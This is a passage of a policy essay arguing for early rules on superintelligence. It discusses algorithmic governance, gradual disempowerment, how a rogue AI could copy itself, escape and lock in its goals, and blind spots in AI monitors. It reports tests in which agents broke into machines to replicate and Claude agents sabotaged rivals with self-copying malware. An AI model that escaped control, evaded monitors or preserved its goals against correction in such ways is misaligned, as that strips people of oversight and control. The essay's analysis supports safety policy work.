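Court rulings provide some evidence that people can keep control when they hand decisions to algorithms. *The contractual vacuum*, a study of how governments buy AI, describes a Dutch case about an algorithmic system for detecting welfare fraud. The District Court of The Hague held that the system violated the right to private life because its interference with that right was not transparent or foreseeable enough. The judges did not need to understand the system to rule against it, since its opacity was part of what made it unlawful. The UK Court of Appeal likewise held that a police force had used automated facial recognition unlawfully.

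Review can come later, at least while the authorities have another way to do the work. Dutch officials could go on looking for fraud without the system. A court would find it much harder to ban a system that had replaced everyone who knew how to do the job. *The contractual vacuum* describes a related problem. When an agency buys AI from a company, the agency stays formally responsible for each decision, but the company holds much of the information a court needs. Smuha (2026) notes in *AI, the Rule of Law, and Algorithmic Rule by Law* that governments already use such systems to allocate welfare benefits and assess asylum applications.

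### Defences of algorithmic rule

*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* suggests that people may overestimate the problem of opacity. Many public systems use simple models such as decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions that anyone can follow. For more complicated models, researchers have promising ways to explain individual outputs. This argument works well for a tax office, which can often choose a simple model, but it is much weaker for the large neural networks behind today's most capable AI, whose behaviour nobody can fully explain.

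Chomanski (2022), in *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, takes the threat to legitimacy seriously and finds that it has troubling implications for social justice, but argues that governments still have good reasons to rely on algorithms to support their decisions. Fortes reports that Danaher later became more positive, arguing in an essay that algorithms can also make people freer, for example by picking out the options that suit their goals from a confusing array.

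Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity makes government illegitimate only because it leads to violations of officials' duties and people's rights. For example, a tax inspector who won't tell you why you face an audit wrongs you, because officials owe you reasons and you have a right to challenge them. But an algorithm doesn't seem to have duties in the way an inspector does, so the standards for judging human rulers don't apply to it with quite the same force. Volkov concludes that critics of rule by algorithm need a better explanation of why it is illegitimate, not that it is legitimate. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) had already made a related criticism, that critics of automated decision systems largely invoke legitimacy without engaging with political philosophers' work on it.

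Volkov's objection is easy to answer for present systems, because a ministry that uses an algorithm keeps all its duties to the public and breaks them if it can't give reasons. The objection has more force against a future system that governs with no humans behind it, because nobody would then owe the public reasons. But the case for early rules doesn't depend on a theory of legitimacy, since people would have lost control to a machine that nobody could remove even if it did no wrong in the philosophical sense.

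### Albania's AI minister

Danaher considered the objection that an algocracy is really ruled by the people who design it. He answered that such systems can grow beyond their designers' understanding, and that rule by designers would not be reassuring anyway. In Albania's case, the designers seem to matter more than the machine.

In September 2025, Albania's government gave ministerial rank to Diella, an AI system with a human-looking avatar. Diella began as a chatbot that the country's National Agency for Information Society built with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (Pérez, 2026). The government announced that Diella would choose the winners of all public supply contracts, worth more than a billion dollars a year, to prevent corruption and bias. *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory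 Review, 2025) recounts that the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Andrew Sorota worried that citizens may be too quick to welcome algocracy, or rule by algorithm, where democratic institutions are failing.

ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that, a year later, investigators were looking into the agency that built Diella over an alleged scheme to rig tenders. Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) went further and called Diella a smokescreen for a plan to embezzle public money. These are allegations about what people did, not about choices the software made.

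On September 25, 2026, Prime Minister Edi Rama still defended Diella at the UN General Assembly as a way to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). By the end of October, the commentator Thoma Gëllçi saw signs that Rama was beginning to understand what Diella is, and called this good news in *Kryeministri po e kupton çfarë është Diella*.

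*Albania's AI Turn* (Hasanaliaj, 2026) asks who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. In Diella's case, the people in charge are probably still those who choose the software's data and criteria and decide when to follow its advice. They could go on favouring particular bidders while Diella gets the blame. The government's announcement was only a statement of intent, so it is weak evidence of how much the software decides. But it shows that a government was willing to give an AI system formal authority when AI was much weaker than it is now. Many people would be more tempted to give authority to a system that really was more honest and competent than their officials.

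### Algo norms and algorithmic law

Two legal scholars have discussed such everyday systems and superintelligence together. Håkan Hydén (2020), a Swedish sociologist of law, distinguishes an algorithm's technical instructions from the rules of conduct that result when people live with it, and calls those rules algo norms. For example, a video site's software may be programmed to show viewers whatever keeps them watching. People who make videos then learn to open with something shocking, and this becomes a rule of their trade that nobody wrote or voted for.

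An algo norm appears only in its effects, so researchers have to start from a pattern of behaviour and work back to the software that caused it, whereas a lawyer can start from the text of a law and work out what it requires. Users can't easily avoid these norms, because they are part of the technology. Hydén thinks that engineers are becoming society's new rule-makers and considers this a loss for democracy.

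Hydén names three main challenges for AI: energy costs, the singularity and governance. The article only briefly discusses the singularity, a hypothetical point at which, according to some researchers, technological growth might become uncontrollable and irreversible. Hydén gives no argument of his own that this will happen and doesn't explain how algo norms would lead to it. Fortes, who summarises a handbook chapter by Hydén from the same year, puts the idea more strongly and writes of a superintelligence that dominates humankind.

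Hydén's account of the lawmaker's dilemma is more useful. Lawmakers need to understand a technology to regulate it well, but nobody has that understanding when the technology is new, so in practice governments wait and learn by trial and error. But AI can develop further without human involvement, so by the time governments have learned enough, it might be too late to intervene. Hydén wants governments to act in advance but admits that they mostly can't. He doesn't resolve this dilemma, which other supporters of early rules also face.

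Fortes covers both senses of algocracy. In "governance by algorithms", which is Danaher's subject, software shapes decisions that people still formally make. In "government by algorithms", a superintelligence takes over the state and uses its power for its own ends, which Fortes calls functionally equivalent to a dictatorship.

He relied on interviews with 23 leading figures in AI, published by the writer Martin Ford in 2018, for expert opinion on the danger. Most of those he cites thought it was premature to worry about superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio said then that such scenarios were unrealistic and incompatible with how people built AI. Bengio now co-chairs the UN panel that warned in 2026 about loss of control, so these interviews are poor evidence of what experts think today.

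Fortes proposes an "algorithmic law" to address both dangers. It would bring algo norms into line with democracy and fundamental rights and subject any superintelligence to checks and balances. It would also require algorithms to incorporate responsibility, transparency, auditability, incorruptibility and predictability. A legislature could write parts of this into a statute for ordinary software. For example, Fortes wants states to build up the expertise to audit private companies' algorithms and to review them periodically.

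The part of the proposal on superintelligence is little more than a list of aims. Fortes doesn't name a body to do the checking, a test a system must pass, or a penalty for failing it. He describes methods of control from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, such as cutting a system off from the outside world or shutting it down at signs of danger, but doesn't make any of them a legal duty. The requirement of predictability also conflicts with his own article, which accepts that an AGI's specific behaviour can't be predicted.

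Checks and balances are a doubtful model too. They work in a constitution because courts, parliaments and armies each have some power over the others. A legal right alone wouldn't enable a parliament to check a superintelligence, so people would have to impose the checks while they still had power over the system. This is a reason to legislate early, though Fortes doesn't make the argument in this form.

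The comparison with dictatorship may also understate the danger. Dictators need soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and they fall when enough of these people stop obeying. A government that relied on machines instead would not have this weakness.

### Gradual disempowerment

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that large institutions serve human interests partly because they can't work without people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. This gives ordinary people bargaining power even where their formal rights are weak. As AI takes over the work, institutions have less reason to serve people's interests.

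Suppose a state gets half its revenue from taxes on wages, so a general strike is a serious threat. If AI-run companies later supply 95 percent of the revenue, the same strike puts only 5 percent at risk. Voting and property rights might remain in law, but the state would have much less to lose by ignoring them.

Competition pushes companies to automate decisions, because a company that keeps people in charge when machines do better will lose business to one that doesn't. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others. Those who gain economic power can use it to influence politics and culture, and the resulting laws and opinions can favour more automation. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humanity could lose its influence permanently without any machine seizing power.

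This theory goes beyond Danaher's fear that people would no longer understand the decisions that govern them, because people could understand everything that was happening and still be unable to change it. The theory also doesn't depend on AI being misaligned. Every system might do exactly what its operator asked, while the combined result was something no one wanted.

One objection is that people can have influence without working. Pensioners live largely on savings and public money, and they are politically powerful in many democracies because they vote. If people own the AI companies or tax them, everyone might live this way. But pensioners depend on a state that other people staff and defend. No society has tested whether pensioners would keep their rights if the state no longer needed human workers or soldiers.

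Aligned AI advisers would probably see the danger coming and warn people about it, and they might also help people agree on limits. But a warning wouldn't remove the competitive pressure. Each company could know where the process was leading and still automate, because its rivals would otherwise take its customers. Stopping the process would then depend on governments, which face similar pressure from one another.

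A sceptic can also object that if the machines really do obey their operators, the few people who own or command them may end up in control. That would be terrible for everyone else, but it would concentrate power among humans rather than take control from humanity as a whole. To answer this objection, Kulveit and colleagues have to show that competition would eventually force even the owners to hand over their decisions to the machines. This is plausible for companies in a fierce market, but much less so for a single government with no serious rivals.

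The objection that matters most for the present argument is that disempowerment could take decades. Step 4 would then be much weaker, just as it would be if superintelligence arrived slowly. How long governments could wait depends partly on how fast the alternatives to AI disappear. If an agency hands its casework to AI and stops hiring, and 8 percent of its 1,000 caseworkers leave each year, 434 remain after ten years and 189 after twenty. In the early years, a parliament that disliked the results could return to human decisions with moderate effort. Later it would first have to train new caseworkers, with few experienced ones left to teach them.

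A slow loss of control gives lawmakers more warning than a sudden one, but it becomes harder to correct the longer they wait. It also makes a sudden loss more dangerous. If tax offices, banks and armies already ran on AI, a misaligned superintelligence would have little left to seize, and people would have fewer ways to manage without it. Governments could limit both dangers by requiring essential services to keep enough trained staff to run without AI, and to practise doing so. Such a rule would be easy to adopt now, while most of those staff still have their jobs.

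## Would a loss of control be permanent?

An agency that has kept some trained caseworkers can take its work back from a machine, at a price. Step 3 of the argument for early rules is that people could do nothing of the kind after losing control of a superintelligence. Whether that is true depends on what "permanent" means, and there are three degrees of irreversibility:

- **Costly to undo:** people could reverse the change with enough time, money or suffering.
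- **Impossible for the people affected to undo:** they can't reverse it, but somebody else could.
- **Impossible for anyone to undo.**

Extinction is irreversible. Deep dependence on AI is hard to undo at first, and may become impossible to undo as people's skills and institutions decline. If people instead live on under a machine they can't remove, their subordination is permanent only if the machine keeps both its goals and its power. The machine could hand power back, or a stronger rival could take it away.

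*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats surviving people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both their influence over what matters and every realistic means of restoring it, so dependence alone isn't enough. Subordination needn't look like a dictatorship. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes three forms that Bales distinguished in 2024: AI systems might exercise power over people, undermine people's ability to get what they want, or become the ones that determine humanity's future.

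### Copies

Switching off one computer does not stop copies of an AI running on others. Euronews (2026) reported that in tests with deliberately planted security flaws, AI models broke into computers, copied themselves and attacked more machines from there. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried more about criminals using such agents than about an AI that spreads on its own. According to AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent would also have to get its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) out of a guarded system and find money or computing power to survive on its own. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, notes that AI systems have already broken into and out of computer systems, but a full escape is still hypothetical.

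Deleting an AI that has escaped control works only if defenders remove nearly every copy. Suppose 10,000 copies are running and defenders delete 99 percent of them. If the remaining 100 double every day, there will be 10,000 again within a week. The largest models would find it harder to spread this way because they need servers full of scarce and expensive chips, whose owners have a strong reason to watch for intruders. But OpenAI took weeks to notice what its agents were doing on its own network.

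Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, asked what the United States could do quickly and alone against an AI that had already spread around the world. He considered three extreme measures:

- **Nuclear explosions in space.** These produce an electromagnetic pulse that can wreck electronics on the ground. Each would be strong enough over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take some 150 of them. Buildings weaken the pulse, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack.
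- **Shutting down the internet.** It has so many redundant routes that a shutdown would probably be incomplete, and people would lose services they need.
- **A specialised AI that hunts the rogue one.** This is speculative, and the hunter might get out of control too.

Vermeer found none of these reliable and concluded that prevention matters most. He deliberately excluded local steps, such as cutting power to data centres, which people would presumably try much earlier.

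### Decisive advantage

Governments and armies could still oppose an AI that has spread widely. To make its position permanent, the AI would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and resources large enough for it to take over the world whatever anyone else does.

A fast intelligence explosion could turn a small lead into a huge one. At today's pace, with software efficiency doubling every 4.6 months, a developer six months ahead has software about 2.5 times as efficient as its rivals'. If efficiency doubled every two weeks, the same lead would make it about 8,000 times as efficient. Efficient software doesn't by itself build weapons or factories, so these figures overstate the military lead, perhaps by a lot. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber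 people, command more resources and win if they coordinated.

A decisive advantage could produce a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, defined this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and a good singleton might end arms races. But a bad one would lack the usual remedies, because it would have no competitors or neighbours. When a single state ruins its economy, competitors overtake it, some of its people leave, better ideas arrive from abroad, and another state might even invade. Bostrom thought a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and mind control let it stop every challenge from within.

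People could also run a bad singleton. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a tail risk in which human-level AI radically concentrates the global economy and breaks democratic institutions. For everyone outside the ruling group, that outcome might be as hard to undo as rule by an AI.

### Could a machine's goals last?

People have often been wrong about which regimes would last. Hitler's Reich was supposed to last a thousand years and lasted twelve. The Soviet Union broke up after 69 years, which surprised most people who studied it. A regime with a 1 percent chance of falling each year has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century, but only about one chance in 23,000 of lasting a thousand years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, a regime must keep its yearly risk of falling below one in a million.

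Lock-in is a state of the world that, once reached, keeps itself in place for a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI would make such stability technically feasible. Under Riedel's definition, given in *What is lock in*, values are locked in if an AGI singleton exists and its values don't change over time.

Much of what ends human regimes wouldn't affect a machine. Rulers die, and their successors want something else. Three elderly Soviet leaders died in less than two and a half years before Mikhail Gorbachev took over and began the reforms that helped to end the state. A machine doesn't age, and it can protect its goals with the error correction that computers already use. Suppose the goals take a billion bits to write down, and each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in any month. A single copy picks up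 about a thousand errors a month. If the machine keeps several copies, compares them monthly and restores every bit to the majority value, an error gets through only when most copies of the same bit flip in the same month:

| Copies | Average time before an error gets through |
|---|---|
| 3 | 28 years |
| 5 | 8 million years |
| 7 | 2 trillion years |

The calculation assumes that copies fail independently, so the machine would have to keep them far enough apart that no single disaster could destroy them all.

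A machine could store a goal exactly and still stop following it, just as judges have changed the meaning of constitutions without changing the text. Finnveden and colleagues answer that a machine could guard against this by storing whole minds as well as text. It could then run an unaltered copy of the original AI and ask it whether a new policy still serves the original goal.

This is a good argument that lock-in is possible, but it gives little indication of how likely lock-in is. Karnofsky had earlier conceded in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* that his discussion of lock-in, which drew on Riedel's informal notes, was "pretty hand-wavy". A more serious gap is that the machine must be able to build successors that share its goals, which is the alignment problem people haven't solved. A system that escaped because nobody understood alignment might not understand it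 either. It could avoid the problem by copying itself unchanged, but then it would stop improving.

Even so, drifting goals wouldn't help people much, because few of the countless goals a machine could drift towards involve giving power back. The case for early rules also doesn't depend on the loss of control lasting millions of years. If a machine ruled for two centuries and then broke down, everyone alive at the start would have lost control for life.

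### What machines still need from people

Even an AI system whose goals were perfectly preserved would stop if its power failed. People currently run the power plants, mines and chip factories that every AI system depends on, which is the best reason to doubt that a loss of control in the near future would be permanent.

Ajeya Cotra describes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, what it would take for AI to stop depending on humans. An AI population is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after every human had died. Robots would have to maintain the power grid, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips and put up new buildings for the chips. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

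The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it will take much longer. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate from the same year, he put the chance of it happening within twenty years at less than 10 percent, and the chance of it never happening at 10 or 20 percent. His evidence is mostly robots that worked well but spread slowly. Six years earlier he had written that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, and they still aren't. Humanoid robots also have clumsy hands, and one that needs a new elbow motor every week can't replace a worker.

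Lee also pointed to knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the chip industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replied that companies have good commercial reasons to train AI on this knowledge, and that a clever enough system could work it out by trial and error. By the same reasoning as Lee's, if AI did take over the chip factories, people would lack that knowledge and might need decades to get it back.

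An AI's dependence on people gives the most protection against extinction. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer recounts how he and two RAND colleagues started from the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Nuclear war supported the hypothesis, since detonating all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. But the team couldn't rule out extinction from a combination of engineered pathogens, or from the release of a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide. To cause extinction, an AI would need four things: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, people who would help it and hide its actions, and the ability to keep operating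 without people. Vermeer doesn't think the risk justifies stopping AI development, because people also care about the benefits.

Subordination is different, because a ruler can depend on people without answering to them, as kings depended on peasants. Cotra guessed that sustaining today's AI population takes tens of millions of people, and Lee accepted the estimate. Those people could stop the AIs only if enough of them knew what was happening and acted together. Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a society by directing people through head-mounted cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything, but he hoped nobody would put up with it. Cotra worries that once the number of people needed falls to thousands, a small group of coerced or willing helpers would be enough.

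The protection therefore weakens as automation improves, and can do so well before the last human job disappears. Companies now make thousands or perhaps tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If output is 10,000 and doubles annually, it will reach about 10 million a year in a decade. But most of today's robots aren't very useful. Ajeya Cotra suspects the main problem is their software, which AI progress could fix quickly, while Lee also blames their bodies. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots would change his mind, even if the robots weren't very good. Cotra also imagines a stage far beyond self-sufficiency, at which every country relies wholly on an automated military and AI systems could trivially take over if they wanted to.

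### Rival systems and early warnings

Perhaps other AI systems would stop any machine from taking control. Companies already use AI to monitor AI. Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The monitoring caught eight of the attacks in all ten trials and missed 20 in all ten. If it had had an independent 50% chance of catching an attack in each trial, an attack would have had about a one-in-a-thousand chance of escaping all ten. So the misses came from blind spots, and adding more copies of the same monitor would help little. Monitors from several developers should do better, provided that they don't share blind spots.

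Rivalry between AI systems is little reassurance by itself. *Anthropic Claude Agents Wage Malware 'Turf War'* (Ticong, 2026) reports controlled tests in which Claude agents sabotaged their rivals and escalated to malware that copies itself. In July, by contrast, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated. Rivals can prevent any one system from taking sole control, which leaves a chance that one of them sides with people. But human states have checked one another's power for centuries without giving gorillas any say, and rival AI systems could exclude people in the same way.

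A more practical hope is a warning shot, a failure serious enough to change what people do but small enough to recover from. The attack on Hugging Face was one. OpenAI has since overhauled its emergency procedures, and its staff must now pause a suspicious agent unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, Axios reported. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) counts three major incidents in a few months and notes that worried researchers are calling for a slowdown.

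Warnings are of limited use, and OpenAI had already disregarded an alarm in June. Stix and colleagues fear that without an agreed definition of loss of control, officials will either miss real warnings or grow tired of false ones. Because more capable systems may hide their failures better, a year without incidents would be only weak evidence of safety.

People would also have to keep heeding warnings indefinitely. Stix and colleagues expect society eventually to give AI systems so much access that a bad goal or a malfunction could cause a loss of control at any time. If the risk of a permanent loss of control were 1 percent a year, the risk over a century would be 63 percent.

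### Two rogue systems

Suppose officials discover a rogue AI much cleverer than they are. It might run in data centres that people own and staff, paying for computing with stolen money, or it might have its own power plants, chip factories and repair robots.

Either way, officials must first find out what they are facing. RAND tested this with a simulated meeting of senior US security officials about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. As RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports, working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. After that, the options are very different:

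| Step | Needs human-run data centres | Controls its own supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| Cut its power | Staff can do it, though other services on the same servers stop too | Only by attacking sites it can defend |
| Cut its money and access | Banks and companies can block accounts and credentials | Little effect, since it buys almost nothing |
| Stop new chips | Suppliers can refuse to deliver | Only by destroying its factories |
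| Remove the copies | Slow, but the copies can't replace lost machines | It can build machines while people search |
| Run essential services without it | Possible where trained staff remain | Possible only where it leaves people the land and energy |

None of this is easy, even in the first case. There is "no single plug to pull", as Axios put it, because a strong system would run on many computers with many owners. People also couldn't just wait for its hardware to wear out. If a tenth of its chips failed each year, about a third would still work after ten years, and the system could spend those years trying to build its own supply chain. But ordinary people could take every step as part of their jobs, so the loss would be hard to undo but not permanent, as long as they acted in time.

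In the second case, people can fight, bargain or hope that the machine breaks down. Fighting might work against a system with one factory and few defences, but it wouldn't work against one with a decisive advantage, and people could then no longer undo the loss of control.

Real systems will fall somewhere between these cases, and there will be no clear signal when one passes the point after which people can't regain control. Cotra would like someone to map everything that goes into producing AI, from mines to power plants, and track how many people are still needed to keep it running. A government that wanted to know how long recovery would remain possible could start by funding this work.

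## Why make the rules before superintelligence exists?

Governments can't safely plan to act at the last moment if nobody can tell when recovery will stop being possible. That is the simplest argument for step 4, that rules made after a loss of control would come too late. But governments may write bad rules for a machine nobody has built, and the rules themselves can do harm. Economists and legal scholars worked on this problem for decades before anyone applied their work to AI.

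### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology early in its life but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and habits depend on it, and change has become "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

Leaded petrol shows how the world can come to rely on a technology before anyone can prove that it is harmful. American companies began selling it in 1923 to stop engines from knocking. Within two years some doctors warned that the lead would poison the public, but they couldn't prove that the small amounts people breathed in the street were dangerous. By the time researchers could prove it, refineries and engine makers around the world relied on lead, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021.

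The lawmaker's dilemma that Hydén describes is much the same. Superintelligence makes acting late worse, because removing lead took decades but was always possible, whereas nobody could make such a change after a permanent loss of control. Acting early is no easier than usual. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that researchers don't even have clear frameworks for thinking about where recursive self-improvement would lead.

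How much this ignorance matters depends on the rule. Legislators can't tell engineers how to build a safe superintelligence, because nobody knows. They need to know much less to require permission before anyone builds one, although they still have to define what they are restricting. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct later. By that standard, a bad law is a smaller mistake than an uncontrollable machine, because a parliament can repeal the law.

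### What waiting is worth

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, worked out why irreversible decisions deserve extra caution. Suppose a government could flood a wild valley to build a dam. If it waits a year, it can still build the dam and will know more about what the valley is worth, but once it floods the valley it can't reverse the decision. Waiting therefore has extra value, called option value, because it keeps the choice open until the government knows more. Henry showed that a planner who replaces each uncertain outcome with its average, and so ignores the chance to learn, will choose the irreversible option too often.

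The same reasoning applies to superintelligence. The numbers here are invented. Building now gains 100 with probability 0.95 and loses 10,000 with probability 0.05:

building now = 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 10,000 = −405

Waiting costs 10 and reveals for certain whether the machine would be dangerous. People then build it if it is safe and leave it alone if it isn't:

waiting = 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 0 − 10 = 85

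Never building is worth 0, so waiting is the best choice. But if waiting teaches people nothing, they face the same bet again after losing the 10. Waiting and then building is then worth −415, slightly worse than building at once, so their best choice is never to build.

A real delay would probably teach people something, but not everything. Suppose that a dangerous machine shows warning signs in advance with probability q, and a safe one never causes a false alarm. Waiting, and then building unless there is a warning, is worth 85 − 500(1 − q), which is 35 at q = 0.9. With these odds and stakes, waiting beats building at once if q exceeds 2 percent, so even a small chance of a warning justifies a delay. But it beats never building only if q exceeds 83 percent, so building after the delay is justified only if a dangerous machine would very likely have shown warning signs. Yudkowsky and Soares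 would expect a low q, because a system weak enough to test safely may behave differently once it is strong enough to take over.

In the valley example, the government learns about the valley just by waiting, but AI researchers learn much of what they know about control by building powerful systems and watching them fail. Waiting would not have shown anyone how 1,200 of OpenAI's agents behave when they can message one another. A complete halt could therefore lower q, and the case for delay is stronger if researchers can keep studying the systems they already have.

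Some people inside the industry now argue for creating the option to slow AI development. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, signed a statement that society may need "the option to buy time". *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal tools that would make a pause possible, since no company or country wants to slow down alone. It does not call for a pause itself. The request is modest because governments could develop the tools and never use them. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, went further that month and proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

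### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle is, roughly, that people should act against a serious danger before they have proof of it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, one of its best-known critics, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong version of the principle forbids everything, including the precautions, because precautions carry risks too. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. In the same way, a country that gives up superintelligence may give up cures that superintelligence would have found.

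Sunstein still accepted a narrower principle for catastrophes. If people can't put odds on the possible outcomes and one is catastrophic, it can make sense to choose the option whose worst case is least bad, as long as this doesn't require giving up too much. Decision theorists call this rule maximin. In the example above, the worst result is −10,000 for building and 0 for never building, so the maximin choice is never to build.

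It would also require them never to build even if the chance of disaster were one in a billion, which is the usual objection to it. Another difficulty is that not building could also lead to catastrophe, for instance if a superintelligence would have prevented a terrible pandemic. Sunstein's conditions avoid the silliest results, but people who disagree about superintelligence mostly disagree about whether those conditions hold.

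The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, defends a rule that does take account of the odds, which is that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. The night before, engineers at the company that supplied its booster rockets had argued for hours that the cold could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while NASA's engineers thought the risk was about 1 in 100.

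Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might cause human extinction. That rate is about one serious accident in ten million flights. Almost every published estimate of the risk from AI is at least a thousand times higher.

Rules like this face a standard objection that philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count, anyone can block anything by claiming that it might cause a large enough disaster. Price replies that many of the field's leading scientists are worried about AI and that the probabilities they give are far from tiny. That's a good answer if those probabilities have a sound basis. But Price's rule is about which dangers deserve serious attention. Price doesn't argue for a ban, which is a much more drastic step than an inquiry and so needs better evidence.

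### What makes superintelligence a special case

In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) assumed for the sake of argument that superintelligence might arrive this century. They asked which aims governments, whatever their politics, should weigh more heavily than usual in that case.

One of these aims is to avoid turbulence. Countries typically need years or decades to agree on well-considered norms, but an intelligence explosion might be over in months. Bostrom and colleagues expected governments under such pressure to either rush through bad rules or see good ones fall behind events. The risk of hasty legislation is a reason to start while there is still time to draft carefully, though critics of early rules share the same worry.

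Another aim is fairness to people who never agreed to take the risk. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. They argue that because she would share the danger if somebody built a superintelligence, she should also share the benefits. Ordinary liability law compensates victims after the harm, but it can't compensate her if everyone is dead, so anything the law does for her has to be done beforehand.

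Nobody yet knows who will build superintelligence first, so nearly everyone gains from an agreement to share wealth and power. Most people would rather be sure of power over their own life than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten people's lives and a 90 percent chance of none. Once one company or country is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign.

Bostrom and colleagues list quick progress as an aim alongside safety, partly because a superintelligence might greatly extend the lives of people alive when it arrives.

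### How likely is a disaster?

The value of waiting depends on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and experts disagree widely about that. In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median estimate of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

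Estimates from well-known individuals vary even more. Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports 99.99 percent from Roman Yampolskiy, about 20 from Elon Musk, 10 to 25 from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10 to 20 from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun, another pioneer, at below 0.01 percent.

Several insiders sounded more alarmed in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the chance at 70 percent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put it at about 50 percent without giving a date. Chivers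 (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Panels of experts don't agree with one another either. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3 percent by 2030 and 2 percent by 2050. Scribner reports another survey, by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland, in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 at 21.5 percent, about seventy times the first group's estimate for that year. Presumably the two groups had very different events in mind.

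All these numbers have a weak basis. A superintelligence has never existed, so nobody can count how often one goes wrong, and no forecaster has a record of predicting such events. Hinton told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". The estimates also depend heavily on who answers. At a public event on the subject at Harvard, the audience's median estimate was around 50 percent before the discussion started, probably in part because worried people are more likely to attend.

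The numbers also change as people repeat them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei as estimating the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". The Forecasting Research Institute presents his estimate as a 25 percent chance of human extinction, which is a much stronger claim.

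Asking language models doesn't help much, because they learn from what people write. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) describes a test of 241 models from 33 developers on the question that the researchers had answered in 2023. Almost all of the models named loss of control as the most likely cause, but their agreement mostly reflects the human debate.

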